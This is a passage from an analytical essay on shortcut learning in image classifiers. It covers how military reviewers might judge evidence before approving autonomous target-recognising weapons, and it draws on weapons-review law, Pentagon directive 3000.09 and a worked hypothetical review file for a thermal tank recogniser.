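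An explanation can help a tester choose what to test even if it is often wrong. Rudin argues that nobody can trust an explanation that is wrong a tenth of the time. But suppose that 200 properties of a picture might be shortcuts, that one of them is, and that a tester can test only 20. A random choice will include the shortcut 10 percent of the time. If an explanation method ranks the shortcut among its top 20 candidates half of the time, the tester will find it five times as often, and the wrong candidates will only waste some tests. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* similarly argues that approximate explanations can still improve users' working knowledge of a system.

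The same figures show why a clean result is weak evidence. Suppose the tester initially thinks there is an even chance that the network has a shortcut. If it has one, the 20 tests will miss it half of the time. The chance that they find nothing is therefore ½ + ½ × ½, or ¾. Missed shortcuts account for ¼ of that ¾, so after 20 clean tests the tester should still think there is a one-in-three chance that the network has a shortcut.

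Testing also guards against rejecting a good model. A doctor who rejects every model with an implausible explanation may reject one that has found a real sign of disease that doctors have overlooked. *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, a 2026 editorial, treats faithfulness to the model, medical plausibility and benefit to patients as separate properties that each need their own evidence.

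Explanations are only one way to identify possible shortcuts. Branwen describes a 2016 attempt by Wu and Zhang to tell from identity photographs whether people had been arrested. The pictures appeared uniform, and the results seemed strong. After harsh criticism, Wu and Zhang acknowledged that the pictures of criminals were government identity photographs, while organisations such as estate agents and law firms had taken most of the others for their websites. Anyone who knew this could suspect, without examining the network, that it was distinguishing two kinds of photograph. A fair test would use photographs from the same source for both groups, but Branwen knew of no direct replication.

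## Evidence for approving weapons that recognise targets

Before an army fields a weapon that recognises its own targets, officials must decide whether the evidence that it recognises them correctly is good enough. A hospital faces the same decision when it buys a skin-cancer classifier, but shortcuts are more likely in a weapon and can do more damage.

Pictures of enemy tanks are scarce because an army cannot photograph them at will, the way a hospital can photograph its own patients. It may have a few captured vehicles parked on its own training grounds and some footage from one front. Particular vehicles will then appear against particular backgrounds, as they did on MSTAR's patches of grass. The army may later use the weapon on other terrain and in another season. Maven's poor results in snow are a warning, though their cause is uncertain.

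*Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) notes that deployed models benefit from retraining on current pictures from the war zone. This helps them handle terrain and season but can introduce new shortcuts. If a single drone unit supplies every picture of a new enemy vehicle, traces of that unit's camera will predict the label.

War also differs from medicine in that somebody wants the classifier to fail. Suppose a recogniser is right on 20 percent of conflict images, in which the ground suggests the wrong label, and on 99 percent of all others. If 5 percent of the test pictures are conflict images, it scores about 95 percent overall. An enemy who notices that only tanks on grass get hit can park most of its tanks on concrete. Once 80 percent of the pictures are conflict images, accuracy falls to about 36 percent. For a weapon, accuracy on conflict images is therefore more informative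 than average accuracy, because the enemy can change how often such images occur.

An enemy might also use a shortcut to attract fire to the wrong place. The US senator Gallego (2026) warned in a letter that foreign adversaries could trigger incidents by manipulating hastily fielded systems, because the United States might lose access to bases or airspace after an incident. If a recogniser relies on the ground around a vehicle, the enemy need only park a harmless vehicle in the right spot, which is easier than building a convincing dummy tank.

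Every copy of a program has the same shortcut, so errors can occur together. Suppose 100 munitions each have a 1 percent chance of mistaking a lorry for a tank. If the errors are independent, there will be one on average, and the chance of ten or more is below one in a million. But suppose the program makes this mistake whenever there is fresh snow, which happens on one day in a hundred. The average is still one, but on the snowy day all 100 munitions make the mistake. In general, if *n* munitions each err with probability *p* and any two errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of the number of errors is

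*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

Here the variance is 0.99 when *ρ* is 0 and 99 when *ρ* is 1, so the standard deviation grows tenfold. Requiring two munitions to agree before either attacks would cut the risk from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 if their errors were independent. It would not reduce the risk on the snowy day, when both copies of the classifier make the same mistake.

### What the rules require

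Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires any state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The rules most relevant to a target recogniser are in the same treaty. They forbid the use of weapons that an attacker cannot direct at a specific military objective, and they require attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets. Article 36 leaves the method of review to each state and mentions neither testing nor explanation. Lawyers generally take it to cover a weapon's expected use rather than every conceivable misuse, so the reviewer needs to know where the army means to use the recogniser. The intended location also determines whether a cue is a shortcut.

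The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it has reviewed the legality of its weapons as a matter of policy since 1974. Wood and Hamilton distinguish this legal review from testing, which establishes what a weapon can and cannot do, and from the review under Directive 3000.09, in which senior officials decide whether an autonomous weapon meets Pentagon policy.

In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. The deadline for the update passed on 3 September. On 23 September, Wood and Hamilton still described one senior review before development and another before fielding, as in the January 2023 text. That text therefore remains the best guide, though the directive's wording may have changed since.

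The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires enough testing to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected in realistic surroundings, against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures. It also requires technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", to the extent appropriate to the consequences of a mistake. It does not define these personnel or specify what they must be able to explain. An engineer who can account for the origin of every training picture might satisfy the clause, though a stricter reading might require an account of the features inside the network.

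The text also sets no pass mark. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. Several provisions apply well to shortcut learning, although none mentions it. Before fielding, officials must confirm that a system is in place to monitor changes in surroundings, data inputs and use that could cause failures. An approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, surroundings, targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures change substantially.

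Many recognisers do not need the senior review, because it applies only to autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A program that finds and ranks possible targets for a person to choose from is semi-autonomous, so it is exempt from the review but must still meet the testing requirements. If an operator selects a particular formation of enemy tanks, the weapon is semi-autonomous, but if the operator tells it to attack any tank of a certain model, it is autonomous. Some supervised defensive weapons are also exempt, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. A person's approval protects against a shortcut only if that person can recognise the vehicle without relying on the program, which is difficult in a radar image.

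Outsiders know little about how officials apply these rules and cannot tell what reviewers accept as "explainable". DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who said in March 2019 that no weapon had yet required the senior review. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as still disclosing little.

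The June memorandum may shift the emphasis towards testing. It calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and does not mention explainability. It defines reliability as performing without failure "under given conditions", and robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including those outside the intended operating conditions. A recogniser that relies on a shortcut can be reliable without being robust, so an agency that followed these definitions would have to test for both.

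In the same month, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the review process into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), weapons would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target, and the military would have to track failures and near misses. Such records could preserve the images that a recogniser got wrong. But the Pentagon's operational testing office, which would have to check that the weapons work in realistic conditions, faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

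International talks have produced no comparable requirements. In November 2026, states met in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that a clear majority at first backed negotiating a binding protocol on autonomous weapons by 2028. But decisions required consensus, and Russia rejected the word "negotiate". Løvold also blames the United States for weakening the text. On 21 November, the delegates agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its content or whether it would be binding. None of the wordings Løvold quotes mentions explainability, predictability or testing. The 128 countries will keep talking until 2028, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*.

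### Whether a reviewer needs an explanation

One view is that nobody can lawfully review a recogniser without an explanation of how it works. Under Article 36, a reviewer must determine whether the law would prohibit a weapon's use in some or all circumstances, which requires foreseeing what the weapon will attack. Tests show this only for the circumstances they include, so the reviewer also needs to know what the recogniser responds to.

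This argument leaves out the reviewer's option to approve a weapon only for some circumstances, such as open grassland in summer. It is more convincing applied to the commander, who has to verify targets in a particular place on a particular day. A commander who knows that the recogniser relies on the appearance of the ground can decide not to use it after a snowfall. A test in snow would also provide that warning, but a good average score would not.

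The opposing view is that tested reliability is enough to approve a weapon, as it is for much other equipment. Gunners fire shells without understanding the fuze, and armies use sniffer dogs although nobody knows exactly what a dog is smelling. The people nearby care most about what the weapon hits. If a recogniser made fewer mistakes than soldiers with binoculars, rejecting it because nobody could explain how it works could lead to more civilian deaths.

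The comparison with shells is weaker than it looks. The gunner may not understand the fuze, but the engineers who test it do. They know that temperature, damp and vibration can affect it, so they test it over a range of each, and they know they can ignore the colour of the field. That colour may affect a recogniser a great deal, and nobody has a complete list of what else does. Fuzes also tend to fail one at a time, apart from bad batches. Dogs are a closer comparison, because nobody designed the rule they follow, but that rule can be the wrong one, as it was for the Soviet dogs that ran to the wrong tanks. A handler can also keep testing a dog in the place where it works, whereas an army can't test a recogniser on the battlefield until it is fighting there.

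Good records may be more useful for establishing responsibility after a mistaken attack than an explanation written before the weapon entered service. If the weapon has recorded the picture, investigators can run intervention tests on it, which could identify the cue without a general account of the network.

### A review file for a tank recogniser

Suppose an army wants to approve a munition with a thermal camera, which records heat instead of light, and a recogniser that labels each vehicle "tank" or "other". The army's nine captured enemy tanks don't run, so soldiers towed them into place for the training photographs. The other vehicles drove past a camera. Three cues therefore distinguish the tanks from the other vehicles in the photographs: the tanks are on grass instead of roads, their engines are cold, and the camera used for them adds faint stripes to every picture. The reviewer knows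 none of this and receives the following file, whose figures are all invented for this example.

| Item | Contents |
|---|---|
| Training data | 6,000 pictures of 9 tanks at two army ranges, June to August, one camera; 6,000 pictures of other vehicles on roads in five countries, several cameras |
| Held-out accuracy | 97%, where guessing would give 50% |
| Separate networks trained on part of each picture | Vehicle only, 96%; background only, 88% |
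| Vehicles pasted onto new backgrounds | Same kind of ground, 94%; other kind of ground, 79% |
| New site, with snow and a different camera | 58% of tanks and 98% of other vehicles correct |
| Internal audit | "Tank" score depends mostly on features labelled "gun barrel", "tracks" and "rear deck" |
| Limits of use | Grass or bare soil, April to October |

The record of the training data is the easiest evidence to obtain. By sorting the pictures by label, place and camera, the reviewer can see that both the grass and the camera are correlated with the tanks. The reviewer cannot find the problem with the engines this way, because nobody noted whether they were running. The record also shows only that the network could have used these cues, not that it did. With only nine tanks, the 6,000 pictures are less varied than their number suggests. If the held-out pictures show the same nine tanks,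 a network could score well by recognising their dents.

The background-only network gets 88 percent right, so it must be using something in the surroundings. This could be the grass or the stripes, which cross the whole picture, and the score does not show which. A network could reach the vehicle-only score of 96 percent without learning the shape of a tank, because a cut-out tank still has a cold engine and faint stripes.

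These two scores come from separate networks, whereas the pasted pictures test the recogniser itself. Pasting alone lowers its score by 3 points, and the wrong kind of ground lowers it by another 15, which is good evidence that the recogniser relies on the ground. The test can't show whether it relies on the engines, because they move with the vehicle. The test also gives little evidence about the stripes, since each pasted picture combines areas from two photographs.

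Testing at a new site can expose a cue that nobody suspected, provided that the cue changes there. The recogniser misses 42 percent of the tanks at the new site, but the ground and the camera both changed, so the reviewer cannot tell which was responsible. Photographing the same tanks with both cameras would help to separate the two effects. The test again cannot show whether the recogniser relies on engine heat, because soldiers towed the tanks to this site too, so their engines were cold. In a war, enemy tanks will often have hot engines, and the recogniser may miss them. Worse, it may label a civilian lorry a tank if the lorry has stood in the cold all night. The 98 percent score on other vehicles does not reveal this risk, because those vehicles had all just driven to the site.

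One site is also a very small sample. Suppose the army tested ten sites, took 30 pictures at each, and the recogniser got all 300 right. If the pictures from any one site succeed or fail together, these are only ten trials. By the reasoning that led Kanal's group to require 59 targets, ten successes support a claim that the recogniser works at at least 74 percent of sites, because 0.74¹⁰ is just under 0.05. A claim of at least 95 percent would require 59 sites chosen at random from the places where the army will fight, and no army can choose sites that way before a war.

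The internal audit has the best chance of exposing the classifier's reliance on engine heat. An engineer who looks at the pictures that most activate "rear deck" may notice that the deck is cold in all of them. But the engineer may also accept the label without checking further, because a rear deck is part of a tank. A soldier who had helped to tow the tanks could have raised the same suspicion without an audit. The army can easily test it by photographing lorries before anyone has started them, and tanks with a heater under the deck, and checking whether the labels follow the heat. The audit would probably miss the stripes, which could look like meaningless noise, and it would miss any feature that none of the army's pictures activates.

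The limits of use can make a known shortcut harmless, though they cannot reveal one. For instance, they could keep the munition to places where all vehicles stand on grass. The ground there would not help the munition tell vehicles apart, so the army would need to test other vehicles on grass before accepting this limit. The munition can enforce some limits itself by checking its position and the date. The 2023 directive requires a weapon to break off an attack or consult the operator if it cannot complete the attack within its limits. But no one can write limits for a cue that nobody has identified. The limits in this file include both a cold lorry in a field in May and a tank that the enemy has parked on matting laid over the grass. On this evidence, the reviewer should refuse to let the munition attack on its own, and ask for the pictures of cold lorries first.

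An approval also covers only one version of the network. Wood and Hamilton point out that small changes to the data or training can alter a model's behaviour, and that testing one version can take longer than producing the next. If each update had a 2 percent chance of introducing a serious new shortcut, the chance that at least one of 50 updates introduced one would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent.

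Wood and Hamilton propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence firms, so that review happens during development rather than afterwards. In this example, an adviser would have been most useful before the photography, when somebody could still have parked lorries on the grass and let them cool. But the firm would decide when to ask for advice, and advisers may be reluctant to reject a product they helped to shape, so the army would still need independent testers with pictures the firm has never seen. A computer can repeat the background and pasting tests on every new version overnight, but the testers must keep collecting pictures from new sites. If the engineers adjust each version until it passes on the same snow pictures, the recogniser will eventually work on those pictures but perhaps not on any others taken in snow.
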